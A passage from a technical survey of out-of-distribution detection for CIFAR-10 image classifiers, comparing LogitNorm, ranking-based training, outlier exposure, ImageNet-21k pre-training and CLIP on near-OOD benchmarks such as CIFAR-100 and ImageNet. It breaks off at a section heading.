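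The gain is much larger on house numbers than on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, the share of ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order (100% minus the AUROC) falls from 8.5% with the ordinary network and MSP to 1.75%, a cut of about 80%. On CIFAR-100 it falls from 12.8% to 9.05%, or about 30%. Unchecked growth in logit length therefore looks like a major cause of overconfidence about house numbers but a smaller cause for classes similar to the original ten. This fits the tiger example, because a tiger's logits point in nearly the same direction as a cat's, and fixing their length does not change that direction.

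The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of logit length, because changing the loss also changes the features the network learns. LogitNorm also lowers the AUROC on the reverse test, from 78.47% to 74.57%. If long logit vectors were the main cause of overconfidence everywhere, LogitNorm should have helped there too.

### Teaching the network an order of classes

An ordinary label marks a picture as a cat but doesn't show that "dog" is a better second guess than "truck". Ranking methods supply that information. The idea is that a network may give an unfamiliar image a confident top label, but will often rank the remaining classes in an odd order.

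*RankOOD* starts from an ordinary trained classifier. For each class, it takes the training images the classifier labels correctly and counts how often the classifier ranks every other class second, third and so on. It then picks the order that agrees best with these counts. In its four-class example, 100 images belong to class 2. The classifier ranks class 1 second for 80 of them, class 3 third for 75 and class 4 last for 80, so the order for class 2 is 2, 1, 3, 4.

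A new network then trains on the usual cross-entropy loss plus 0.8 times a ranking loss. If $\pi_i$ is the class that should come in place $i$, the ranking loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{10} \log \frac{e^{z_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{10} e^{z_{\pi_j}}}$$

The first term of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The second leaves out the correct class and treats the expected runner-up as the right answer among the other nine, and later terms continue down the expected order in the same way. For a new image, the detector looks up the expected order for the predicted class and lowers the score for each position where the image's ranking differs. It also compares the logits with typical values from training images.

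Unfamiliar images break the order more often. For images that the new network labels "airplane", *RankOOD* reports 0.92 for CIFAR-10 and 0.55 for CIFAR-100. It describes these figures as the chance that the last place is right when all earlier places are right. With ten classes, that chance would always be 100%, because only one class would be left for the last place. The figures must therefore measure something slightly different, perhaps how often the whole order is right.

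The special score matters less than the training. With plain MSP, the average over the near and far sets rises from about 89.4% on the ordinary network to 91.6% on the one trained with the ranking loss. CRAFT uses the same kind of counts, but it fine-tunes the existing network instead of training a new one. It also keeps the full table of probabilities for each place instead of a single order.

Later work by Denipitiyage and colleagues casts some doubt on whether the improvement comes from the order itself. They compared ranking with self-distillation, in which a second network of the same kind learns from both the label and the first network's probabilities for each image, say 93% cat and 5% dog. They also proposed combining the two in a method called PL-KD, which rewards the right order but penalises a swap less when the first network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities. They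 trained all the networks for 100 passes and used the same score for each, the gap between the top logit and the average of the rest.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FPR95, average of CIFAR-100 and TIN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 61.3% |
| RankOOD | 94.1% | 36.4% |
| Self-distillation | 94.9% | 31.3% |
| PL-KD | 94.7% | 30.1% |

The FPR95 values are most likely the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, since the figure for ordinary training matches OpenOOD's. Self-distillation has no ranking loss, yet it beats RankOOD and is only slightly behind PL-KD. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the network on how plausible the wrong classes are for each image. RankOOD provides this information more crudely, using one ranking for every image in a class. This lowers accuracy by a point because an unusual cat has to fit the same ranking as a typical one.

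The same team gives a mathematical argument for why this helps. In their simplified model, an unfamiliar image has the distinctive features of one class but none of the features that this class shares with related classes. The logits of the related classes are then unusually low, which reverses the normal order, and self-distillation strengthens the difference. This assumption fits an orange labelled "frog" better than a tiger, which shares fur, four legs and a muzzle with both dogs and cats.

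### What the gains suggest about the cause

LogitNorm and the ranking methods seem to treat large logits differently. LogitNorm removes the training reward for them, whereas ranking can produce very large ones. In a CIFAR-100 network trained with *RankOOD*, the top logit averaged about 54 for familiar images that the network assigned to one particular class, while the logits for unfamiliar images stayed near zero.

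Large logits are therefore harmless if only familiar images produce them. Ordinary training makes logits larger but does nothing to keep them small on unfamiliar images. PL-KD and LogitNorm both weaken this tendency, which may be why their benefits overlap. With the logit-gap score, Denipitiyage and colleagues measured an average near-OOD AUROC of 87.5% for ordinary training, 91.9% for PL-KD, 92.2% for LogitNorm and 92.6% for the two together. If the two methods addressed separate causes, combining them should have improved on LogitNorm alone by much more than 0.4 points.

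These results date from November 2026. The 92.6% average is among the best for networks trained only on the ten classes, but it is little advance on the 92.68% that *OpenOOD v1.5* already lists for RotPred, a 2019 method that also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. The *RankOOD* compilation leaves RotPred out, which makes LogitNorm look like the leader.

The practical gain is also modest. LogitNorm lowers the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 53.08% to 34.37%. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 from unseen classes, there would be about 3,400 false alarms instead of 5,255, but still fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real.

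### How large the near/far gap is

With MSP, the standard networks score 87.19% on CIFAR-100 and 91.46% on house numbers, a gap of 4.3 points. The difference looks larger in FPR95, which falls from 53.08% to 25.82%. A user who wanted to catch 95% of the unseen images would get about half as many false alarms with house numbers as with CIFAR-100.

Some far sets are harder than others. MSP scores 92.63% on handwritten digits and 89.89% on textures, but only 88.92% on scenes, almost the same as its 88.87% on TIN, which counts as near. The labels "near" and "far" are a rough guide to difficulty, and the gap between near and far scores depends heavily on the choice of far set.

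How much harder CIFAR-100 is than house numbers also depends on the detector. LogitNorm misorders about 9% of pairs on CIFAR-100 and 1.75% on house numbers, a ratio of about five to one, compared with only 1.5 to one for MSP. Better training has nearly eliminated the errors on house numbers, but much of the error on CIFAR-100 remains.

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) left the OpenOOD networks unchanged but had the detector store the features of test images that looked least familiar, then lower the score of any image resembling them. Compared with the ordinary nearest-neighbour score, this raised the average far-OOD AUROC from 92.96% to 95.77%, but the near-OOD average only from 90.64% to 90.96%. The near-OOD FPR95 worsened from 34% to 36%. House numbers score as unfamiliar and resemble each other, so finding a few helps to find the rest. But a tiger that already scores as familiar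 is unlikely to be stored.

The choice of test sets can affect which score looks best. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that the maximum logit and the energy score tended to do best, and attributed this to their sensitivity to the size of the features. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used six outside collections, such as house numbers, textures and scenes, but not CIFAR-100. In the OpenOOD figures, the energy score is also slightly ahead of MSP on house numbers but behind it on CIFAR-100.

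*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared the image sets without using confidence, by estimating how sharply the loss curves when the network's weights change slightly. The largest curvature was 6.1 times the CIFAR-10 value for the near sets (CIFAR-100 and TIN) and 16.9 times for the far sets. By this measure, even the near sets look clearly different from CIFAR-10 on average, although errors on individual images remain.

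### Why the reverse test is harder

When the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 supplies the unseen images, the common scores are close to 79%, and the highest in the compilation is 79.38%. MSP is 8.7 points lower than when the network is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100.

Lower accuracy is an obvious candidate. The CIFAR-100 networks label only 77.25% of their own test images correctly. If $a$ is the accuracy, the AUROC splits into a part for correctly labelled ID images and a part for the mistakes:

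$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose confidence does not separate the mistakes from OOD images, so that $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 50%. Then $A_{\text{right}}$ is about 86.9% for the CIFAR-100 network and 89.1% for the CIFAR-10 network, and the gap shrinks from 8.7 points to 2.3. If $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 60% instead, the remaining gap is 4.7 points. Under these assumptions, the extra mistakes explain roughly half to three quarters of the drop.

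MSP scores 13 points lower on house numbers with the CIFAR-100 network than with the CIFAR-10 network. The closeness of the classes cannot explain this drop, since house numbers are no closer to leopards and tractors than to cats and trucks. Closeness seems the more intuitive explanation because CIFAR-100 has many animals and vehicles that resemble those in CIFAR-10. But with the CIFAR-100 network, MSP scores 78.42% on house numbers, almost exactly the same as on CIFAR-10, and its average is slightly higher on the near sets than on the far ones.

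When the score uses features, unfamiliar images that are close to the training classes are harder to detect. The nearest-neighbour score on the CIFAR-100 network reaches 84.15% on house numbers and 83.34% on TIN, but only 77.02% on CIFAR-10. The curvature results are consistent with this. For CIFAR-100 networks, the near sets have only 2.2 times the curvature of familiar images, compared with 6.1 times for CIFAR-10 networks.

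An unfamiliar image also has more chances to match a class when there are a hundred of them. The published results can't separate this effect from that of lower accuracy, because the networks with more classes are also less accurate. Probably, mistakes on familiar images reduce MSP's performance in the reverse test, and the similarity between the two collections keeps the feature scores from doing much better.

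### Whether a more accurate network detects better

Vaze and colleagues argued in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022) that a network's accuracy on its own classes closely tracks its ability to detect new ones, and that training the classifier better is enough to make a plain baseline competitive. The formula above partly explains this, since fewer mistakes mean fewer familiar images with low confidence.

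On CIFAR-10, the remaining classification mistakes lower MSP's AUROC by only about two points if $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 50%, so any larger gain would have to come from better features.

Among the methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* that change the training without adding outside images, classification accuracy is a poor predictor of near-OOD detection. RotPred has the highest accuracy, 95.35%, and the highest near-OOD average. But CSI, which is 91.16% accurate, averages 89.51%, better than the ordinary network with MSP. MOS is 94.83% accurate but averages 71.45%. LogitNorm and PL-KD also detect unfamiliar images better than ordinary training does, at slightly lower accuracy.

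This doesn't refute Vaze and colleagues. Most of these networks are within two points of each other in accuracy, and the methods use different losses and scores, which could easily hide a real trend. Still, a user choosing between two CIFAR-10 networks with 94% and 95% accuracy learns almost nothing from those numbers about how each will handle an unfamiliar image, such as a leopard.

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, are a common way to improve both accuracy and confidence. If one network gives a fox a 95% probability of being a cat and another gives it 95% for dog, the average is about half for each, so the MSP falls. If every network gives a tiger 99% for cat, the average is still 99%. Ensembles should help most with images on which the networks guess differently, and least with mistakes they share. The OpenOOD v1.5 results do not include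 such an ensemble, so they don't show how large the gain would be on CIFAR-100. Their MDSEns entry, which scores 61.29% there, combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of one network.

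## What changes when the network has seen more than the ten classes

The networks described so far learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. The best of them in the AUROC table, LogitNorm, reached about 91% on CIFAR-100. Networks that have also learned from other pictures can exceed 99%. Some researchers use the extra pictures as examples of what the network should be unsure about. Others first train the network on a large general collection, then teach it the ten classes.

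### Training a network to be unsure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed the direct approach. The network trains on CIFAR-10 as usual and, at the same time, on a set of outliers, which are images from outside the ten classes. For a CIFAR-10 image $x$ of class $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log p_k(x')\right)$$

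The part in brackets is smallest, at 2.30, when the network gives the outlier a 10% probability of being in each class. For the made-up tiger with logits of 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for the rest, it is 7.7. Training on that image would push the cat logit down, which nothing in ordinary training on cats and ships is designed to do. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, chosen so that accuracy on the ten classes would hardly change.

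"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" took its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the parent collection of both CIFAR sets, and fine-tuned a trained network for ten passes through the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), averaged over all the test collections, rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. For CIFAR-100 alone, Li, Chen and colleagues list an AUROC of 93.3% for outlier exposure in a table of published results.

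The outliers have to be real and varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Pictures from an image generator raised the average AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real photographs raised it to 97.2% in the same experiment. When they used CIFAR-100 classes as the outliers, ten classes gave an average AUPR of 78.5% and thirty gave 85.1%, but further classes added almost nothing. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 worked nearly as well as a much larger sample.

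### Novelty or image source

*OpenOOD v1.5* built a set of outliers whose classes appear nowhere in the test. It started with the 800 classes of the standard ImageNet collection that are not in TIN, then used WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The remaining 597 classes form TIN-597. *RankOOD* compiles the following AUROCs, in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these outliers.

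| Unseen images | Ordinary training, MSP | Outlier exposure with TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.19 | 90.54 |
| TIN | 88.87 | 99.11 |
| House numbers | 91.46 | 99.60 |
| Textures | 89.89 | 97.58 |
| Scenes | 88.92 | 96.58 |
| Handwritten digits | 92.63 | 90.22 |

With ordinary training, CIFAR-100 and TIN are about equally hard to tell apart from CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure removes 92% of the misordered pairs on TIN but only 26% on CIFAR-100. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 from unseen classes, a cut-off that catches 95 of them after outlier exposure would raise about 290 false alarms if the unseen images came from TIN and about 3,630 if they came from CIFAR-100.

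So on CIFAR-100 the extra images bring no advantage over LogitNorm, which uses none. The three other methods in the compilation that train on outliers score slightly lower, between 87.47% and 89.88%.

The network may have learned to recognise ImageNet pictures. TIN and TIN-597 share no classes, but both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Separating images by source would not help on CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source as CIFAR-10.

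The reverse test strengthens the suspicion. When the network trains on CIFAR-100 with the same outliers, its AUROC rises from 82.07% to 99.89% on TIN but falls from 78.47% to 76.70% on CIFAR-10. This network mislabels nearly a quarter of its own test images, so if it relied on what the pictures show, it probably couldn't recognise TIN's objects as new almost without error.

With outlier exposure, a network can learn to detect outliers by appearance alone. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage, for both the training outliers and the test images. After training on mild damage, the network separated severely damaged images from clean ones with an average AUROC of 98%. Both groups showed the same ten classes, so the network could only have told them apart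 by appearance.

Image source is probably not the whole explanation, though. *OpenOOD v1.5* attributes the high scores on TIN to its similarity to the training outliers, which could mean similar content as well as similar appearance. The 203 removed classes were the ones most closely related to CIFAR, so the training outliers included few animals or vehicles like those in CIFAR-100. Removing those classes keeps the test fair, but it also leaves out the outliers most useful for training.

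In tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, exposure to TIN-597 also lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on STL-10, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-C, which show familiar classes with a changed appearance. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet photographs, and a network trained to give low confidence on such photographs would do badly on them even when they showed cats and ships. CIFAR-10-C contains no ImageNet photographs, however, so the loss of accuracy there must have some other cause.

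The 2018 version avoids the problem of image source because its outliers come from the same parent collection as the training images. Its weakness is that Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves from the outliers but left in other pictures of the same objects. The collection had labels for some 75,000 nouns, so it must have included other tigers and buses, and some cats and ships too. The score of 93.3% is higher than the 90.54% with TIN-597, but the matching source, the overlapping classes or the different network could each account for the difference. Other researchers cannot easily separate these causes now that the parent collection is offline.

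Hendrycks and colleagues were aware of the danger. In their text experiments, outliers that differed too obviously from the training data gave the network "easy-to-learn cues" and made it a weaker detector. Some later researchers leave the method out of their comparisons. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024), for example, omits the method's near-OOD scores on the CIFAR-10 benchmark as unfair, because the training outliers are so closely tied to Tiny ImageNet (TIN).

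### Pre-training on ImageNet-21k

A much larger improvement on CIFAR-100 came in 2021 from networks that had never been trained to give low-confidence predictions. Fort and colleagues started with networks that other researchers had trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a photo collection with about 21,000 classes. They fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-10, without any outliers, and tested the networks on CIFAR-100.

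| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | 98.10% | 98.42% | 97.68% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT combined | 98.70% | 98.52% | 97.75% |
| MLP-Mixer | 97.58% | 97.85% | 96.28% |
| BiT R50x1 | 97.47% | 95.52% | 85.87% |
| BiT R101x3 | 97.36% | 94.55% | 85.34% |

A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly compares each patch with all the others. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with simpler operations. The two BiT networks are much bigger ResNets than those in the previous section.

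Plain MSP puts 2.3% of pairs in the wrong order with the ViT, compared with 12.8% with the small ResNet trained from scratch. The ViT has the same ten softmax outputs as any other CIFAR-10 classifier, so the softmax formula does not make high confidence on unseen classes inevitable.

BiT R50x1 is more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the small ResNet (97.47% against about 95%), but its MSP is slightly worse at detecting CIFAR-100 (85.87% against 87.19%). Scoring its features by Mahalanobis distance instead raises detection to 95.52%. The features therefore contain the information needed to separate most unseen images from familiar ones, but the network's confidence doesn't reflect it.

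The last layer shows how this can happen. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and if $w_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant, each gap is

$$z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)^\top h + b_i - b_j$$

The ten probabilities depend only on the differences between the ten classes' lists of weights, which span at most nine independent directions. The feature vector $h$ of BiT R50x1 has 2,048 numbers, so it can change in at least 2,039 independent directions without changing any of the probabilities. A tiger could lie far from every cat in those directions, and the network could still label it "cat" with 99% confidence. The Mahalanobis distance uses all 2,048 directions.

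The same is true of the ViT, whose MSP works well, so the last layer makes such a gap possible but not inevitable. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because MLP-Mixer is only 0.11 points more accurate than BiT R50x1, but its MSP scores ten points higher. Fort and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps ResNets. The type of network alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because *OpenOOD v1.5* found no clear advantage for transformers over ResNets when all of them had trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet collection. The table has one result per network and doesn't show how much results vary between runs, though a ten-point gap that appears in both BiT networks is unlikely to be chance.

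### Later results with pre-trained features

Li, Chen and colleagues raised the score further in 2023 with MOOD, the detector that accepted only two tigers as cats. Its ViT first learns to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet-21k photographs without labels, then trains on their labels, and finally trains on CIFAR-10. The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance.

The MOOD paper's best-known near-OOD figure, 98.30%, comes from the reverse test, in which CIFAR-100 is the training set. The direction is easy to miss because the text at one point calls the pair "CIFAR10-CIFAR100", but the table caption makes it clear. The stated gain of 2.07 points is also measured from 96.23%, Fort and colleagues' score for the reverse test. When CIFAR-10 is the training set, MOOD scores 99.4%, compared with 98.52% for Fort and colleagues' best network.

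The MOOD paper reports a softmax score of only 85.8% on CIFAR-100, but that figure and the five others in its row probably don't come from the MOOD network, because all six are identical to those for an older baseline elsewhere in the paper. Entropy, which measures how evenly the same ten probabilities are spread, scores 97.1%, and it would be strange for two such closely related scores to differ by 11 points on one network. The softmax figure is therefore weak evidence that MOOD is another case of good features and poor confidence.

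Which score works best depends on the network. GradNorm, which uses the gradients of the network's weights, gets 54.43% with the small ResNets trained from scratch, barely better than guessing, but 94.3% with MOOD's network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) found the same kind of dependence in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a much broader comparison of many scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT, with CIFAR-10 among the training sets. They concluded that the learned features largely determine how well detection works.

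For images far from the training set, the best scores on the convolutional networks used distances and angles between features. On the ViT, GradNorm and a score based on how well the features could be reconstructed from a compressed version were consistently competitive. On both types of network, scores based on the class probabilities were best at detecting the network's mistakes on familiar classes. The comparison can't separate the effect of pre-training from that of the architecture, because only the ViT was pre-trained, but it does suggest that a ranking of scores on one kind of network is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

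### A few pictures, or only the names

If a user has one picture of each unseen class, the network can learn from it directly. Fort and colleagues tested this with the combined ResNet and ViT. They left the fine-tuned network as it was and trained a new last layer on its features, with one output for each of the ten familiar classes and the hundred unseen ones. The confidence score is the total probability of the ten familiar classes:

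$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{10} p_c(x)$$

This estimates the membership probability that an ordinary softmax leaves out. With one image per unseen class, the new layer would be trained on 50,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the unfamiliar images, 5,000 times each in this case, to give every class equal weight.

| Pictures per unseen class | AUROC, network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, network not fine-tuned |
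|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.96% | 94.35% |
| 2 | 99.11% | 95.10% |
| 10 | 99.29% | 96.42% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 97.38% |

The fine-tuned network scored 98.52% without seeing any pictures of the unseen classes, so most of its success comes from earlier training. Adding one picture per unseen class removes about 30% of the remaining errors. The names of the unseen classes matter less after fine-tuning, when putting all the unfamiliar pictures into a single eleventh class works about as well as giving each class its own output.

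This no longer tests unfamiliar classes in the ordinary sense, because the added training pictures come from the same hundred classes as the test. Fort and colleagues had in mind a team that discovers an outlier after its system is in use and adds it to the next round of training. The result shows how few pictures such a team might need, but not how the system would handle a class outside those hundred.

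CLIP can be used without pictures of either group. It learned from 400 million captioned images to turn a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers that are similar if the text describes the picture. To classify an image, a user supplies class names, the model compares the image with each name, and softmax turns the similarities into probabilities.

Fort and colleagues first gave CLIP only the ten CIFAR-10 names and got an AUROC of 89.17% on CIFAR-100. CLIP had no training on CIFAR-10 for this task, yet it did better than MSP on the small ResNets, which had trained on all 50,000 pictures. They then added the hundred CIFAR-100 names and used the total probability of the ten CIFAR-10 names as the score, which raised the AUROC to 94.68%. With the added names, a picture of a tiger has a better match than "cat", so the probability moves to "tiger".

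The reverse test gives the same 94.68%, up from 69.49% with only the CIFAR-100 names. The results match because both tests use the same 110 names and the total for one group is always 100% minus the total for the other, so swapping the familiar and unfamiliar groups leaves the AUROC unchanged. The reverse test is harder for CLIP only when it isn't given the names of the unseen classes.

Names are much easier to supply than pictures, but the user still has to know what unfamiliar images might turn up. For house numbers, the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 96.90% to 99.95%. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) has a language model suggest likely outlier names instead. On two difficult sets of unseen classes for ImageNet, this improved the average AUROC by 2.17 points over an earlier CLIP method that used only the familiar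 names. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used house numbers, textures and scenes, not CIFAR-100, so they don't show whether a language model would suggest the right hundred names.

### Whether the classes are still unseen

ImageNet-21k contains labelled photographs of tigers, leopards and buses. A network trained on them has already learned to tell tigers from cats, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 only removes the output for "tiger". On this view, the test classes are not really unseen, and a score of 98% mostly measures how much earlier knowledge survives the fine-tuning. Comparing that score with the 87% of a network that has never seen a tiger would be misleading.

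Researchers treat the two kinds of exposure differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* bars training outliers from sharing classes with the test data, but makes an exception to its usual training rules for large pre-trained models such as CLIP. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that exposure to OOD samples defeats the purpose of OOD detection. They present MOOD as a method that uses no such samples, and point out that it slightly outperforms Fort and colleagues' network even when that network is given ten pictures of each unseen class. But MOOD is trained on ImageNet-21k and its labels, which surely include many of the CIFAR-100 classes.

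Their own experiments show how much those labels matter. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-100 after different combinations of training stages. In every version, training starts with filling in hidden patches of ImageNet-21k photographs.

| Further training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-21k labels | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 labels | 94.6% |
| ImageNet-21k labels, then CIFAR-10 labels | 99.4% |

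A network pre-trained on the ImageNet-21k photographs without their labels can reach 94.6%, well above LogitNorm's 91%, though the two results come from different types of network. Adding the labels cuts the share of misordered pairs from 5.4% to 0.6%. Fort and colleagues found a similar effect in the reverse test when they compared two ViTs of nearly equal accuracy. Using Mahalanobis distance, the ViT pre-trained with labels scored 93.05%, compared with 88.78% for the one pre-trained without them.

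This partly supports the objection. Labels clearly help, but they may do so by improving the features in general rather than because "tiger" is one of them. The table also suggests that the network does more than retain what it had already learned. Training on the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised the score from 90.0% to 99.4%, even though it could have blurred the difference between tigers and cats. One likely reason is that this training draws the familiar images into tighter groups, which makes images outside those groups easier to detect.

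The classes can still reasonably be called unseen, because a tiger is not one of the ten classes the classifier has to choose from, whatever the network learned earlier. The fine-tuned network was never trained to give tigers low confidence, and the BiT results show that pre-training on such objects does not guarantee it. Fort and colleagues had also seen tigers before they sorted the images by eye, so it is fairer to compare their score of 96% with the pre-trained networks.

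Someone who wants a ten-way classifier to reject a picture of a bus has no reason to prefer a network that has never seen one. Prior exposure matters when the classifier may also be given images of things that were missing from the pre-training data, because a pre-trained network's CIFAR-100 score is weak evidence of how well it will reject them.

Fort and colleagues have some evidence from genomics that pre-training can help a network detect classes it has never encountered. They trained a network to classify DNA from ten groups of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on groups discovered after 2016, none of which were in the pre-training data. Switching to a transformer pre-trained on unlabelled DNA raised the AUROC from 64.75% to 77.49%. An unknown part of that gain came from the change of network, and the result was well below the 98% they got on CIFAR-100.

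The most direct check for photographs would be to remove every class related to CIFAR-100 from ImageNet-21k before pre-training, much as was done with the outliers in TIN-597. Neither Fort and colleagues nor Li, Chen and colleagues did this.

Broader pre-training also seems to have limits. In 2025, Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 models from nine families on ImageNet, with six kinds of pre-training. They recommend pre-training on many classes to anyone who relies on a classifier to detect new ones. But for unseen classes similar to the familiar ones, bigger models and more data added useful features only very slowly.

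## What the result can and cannot say about other systems

A CIFAR-100 score measures how one classifier and one way of scoring confidence perform on one pair of image collections. People who cite it usually have a different question, such as which detector to use on larger photographs or whether they can rely on the confidence of a classifier already in use. Results on other collections show how far the score helps answer such questions.

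### Whether the ranking of methods carries over

*OpenOOD v1.5* tested the same methods on networks trained on four datasets. ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. The table gives the average near-OOD AUROC, in percent, for each training dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 78.47 | 82.66 | 74.62 |
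| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 | 71.10 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 80.15 | 82.57 | 76.99 |
| MSP | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 76.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 58.69 | 61.93 | 55.44 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.20 | 82.38 | 78.17 |

The nearest-neighbour score beats ASH by 15 points on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K it trails ASH by 7 points and does worse than plain MSP. LogitNorm is 4 points ahead of MSP on CIFAR-10 but more than 1 point behind it on ImageNet-1K.

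These are some of the largest reversals, so comparing the whole list is fairer. The benchmark has results on all four collections for 19 scores that leave the trained network unchanged. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The rankings of these 19 scores have a correlation of 0.58 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 0.28 between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. With so few scores, a correlation of 0.28 could easily arise by chance.

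Some narrower findings do carry over. The relative Mahalanobis distance beats the ordinary one on all four collections, by between 5 and 22 points.

The cause of the reversals is hard to identify because several things change at once. ImageNet-1K has more classes and larger pictures than CIFAR, and its results come from a bigger network. "Near" also means something different there, because the benchmark's team sorted ImageNet's unseen sets by how badly detectors did on them, not by content. The bigger network can't be the whole explanation, because ASH is already slightly ahead of nearest neighbour on ImageNet-200, where the results come from a ResNet-18, as they do on CIFAR.

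Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared VGG-13, an older convolutional network, with a fine-tuned ViT to study such changes. They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, and TIN. They used CLIP's features to sort the unseen collections into near, middle and far. They then ranked the scores within each experiment and tested which were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

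On near sets, the energy score and the maximum logit were consistently in the top group for VGG-13. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, both are slightly behind MSP and about three points behind nearest neighbour. So the ranking of methods can change even when the training set stays the same, although the two studies also measured success differently.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace much of the variation to how the features are arranged. Long training can lead to neural collapse, in which the features of each class form a tight cluster, the clusters are evenly spread, and the last layer's weights line up with the cluster centres. Scores that compare an image with typical examples of each class work well on such a network. The fine-tuned ViT was further from this state, and other scores did better on it.

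This explanation gives users something to measure before they choose a score, but nobody has shown that it predicts the best score for a new network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not transfer to larger or newer networks. They also did not fully check whether the ViT's pre-training data included the unseen classes.

### Familiar objects that look different

The CIFAR-100 test does not measure whether a detector accepts familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as a blurred cat or a drawing of a ship. Full-spectrum testing measures this by adding altered images of the familiar classes to the ordinary photographs, while keeping the same unseen images as the standard test. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed this design because a classifier should generalise to familiar objects that look different.

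*OpenOOD v1.5* runs the test on ImageNet and adds three kinds of image: images with damage such as noise or blur, images that show the classes in other styles, and images from a newer collection of photographs. On ImageNet-1K, these additions lower MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 60.79%. Most of the other detectors also lose more than ten points.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that the detectors it tested tended to give damaged pictures of known classes lower scores than pictures of new classes. A user who rejected the lowest-scoring images would discard many blurred pictures of known animals, such as dogs, before rejecting the pictures of new ones.

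Rejecting a blurred image of a dog is arguably sensible if the network would have labelled it "cat". *ImageNet-OOD* therefore separates new-class detection, where every altered image of a known class counts as familiar, from failure detection, where only the correctly labelled ones do. The distinction matters here because the network correctly labels only 54% of the enlarged set of familiar images. But even if its confidence could not separate its mistakes from unseen classes at all, the AUROC for correctly labelled images would still fall from about 84% to 70%, so mistakes alone probably don't explain the drop.

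Success on CIFAR-100 is no evidence that a detector can still accept familiar objects when image conditions change, because the two CIFAR collections look so alike. If someone made a good detector also reject every unusually blurry picture, its CIFAR-100 score would hardly change, since such pictures are about equally rare in both collections. But the detector would be useless on a foggy day because it would reject familiar objects that looked blurry.

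Results on CIFAR-10 can even be misleading about how well a method will do on other datasets. MOS, which arranges the classes into groups before comparing them, does poorly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, its score drops the least of all the methods when the altered images are added, from 72.85% to 66.17%, and ends up ahead of MSP's. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared several methods that, like ASH, adjust the features before scoring. A version of ASH did best in the full-spectrum test, despite ASH's weak results on CIFAR-10.

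### Newer benchmarks

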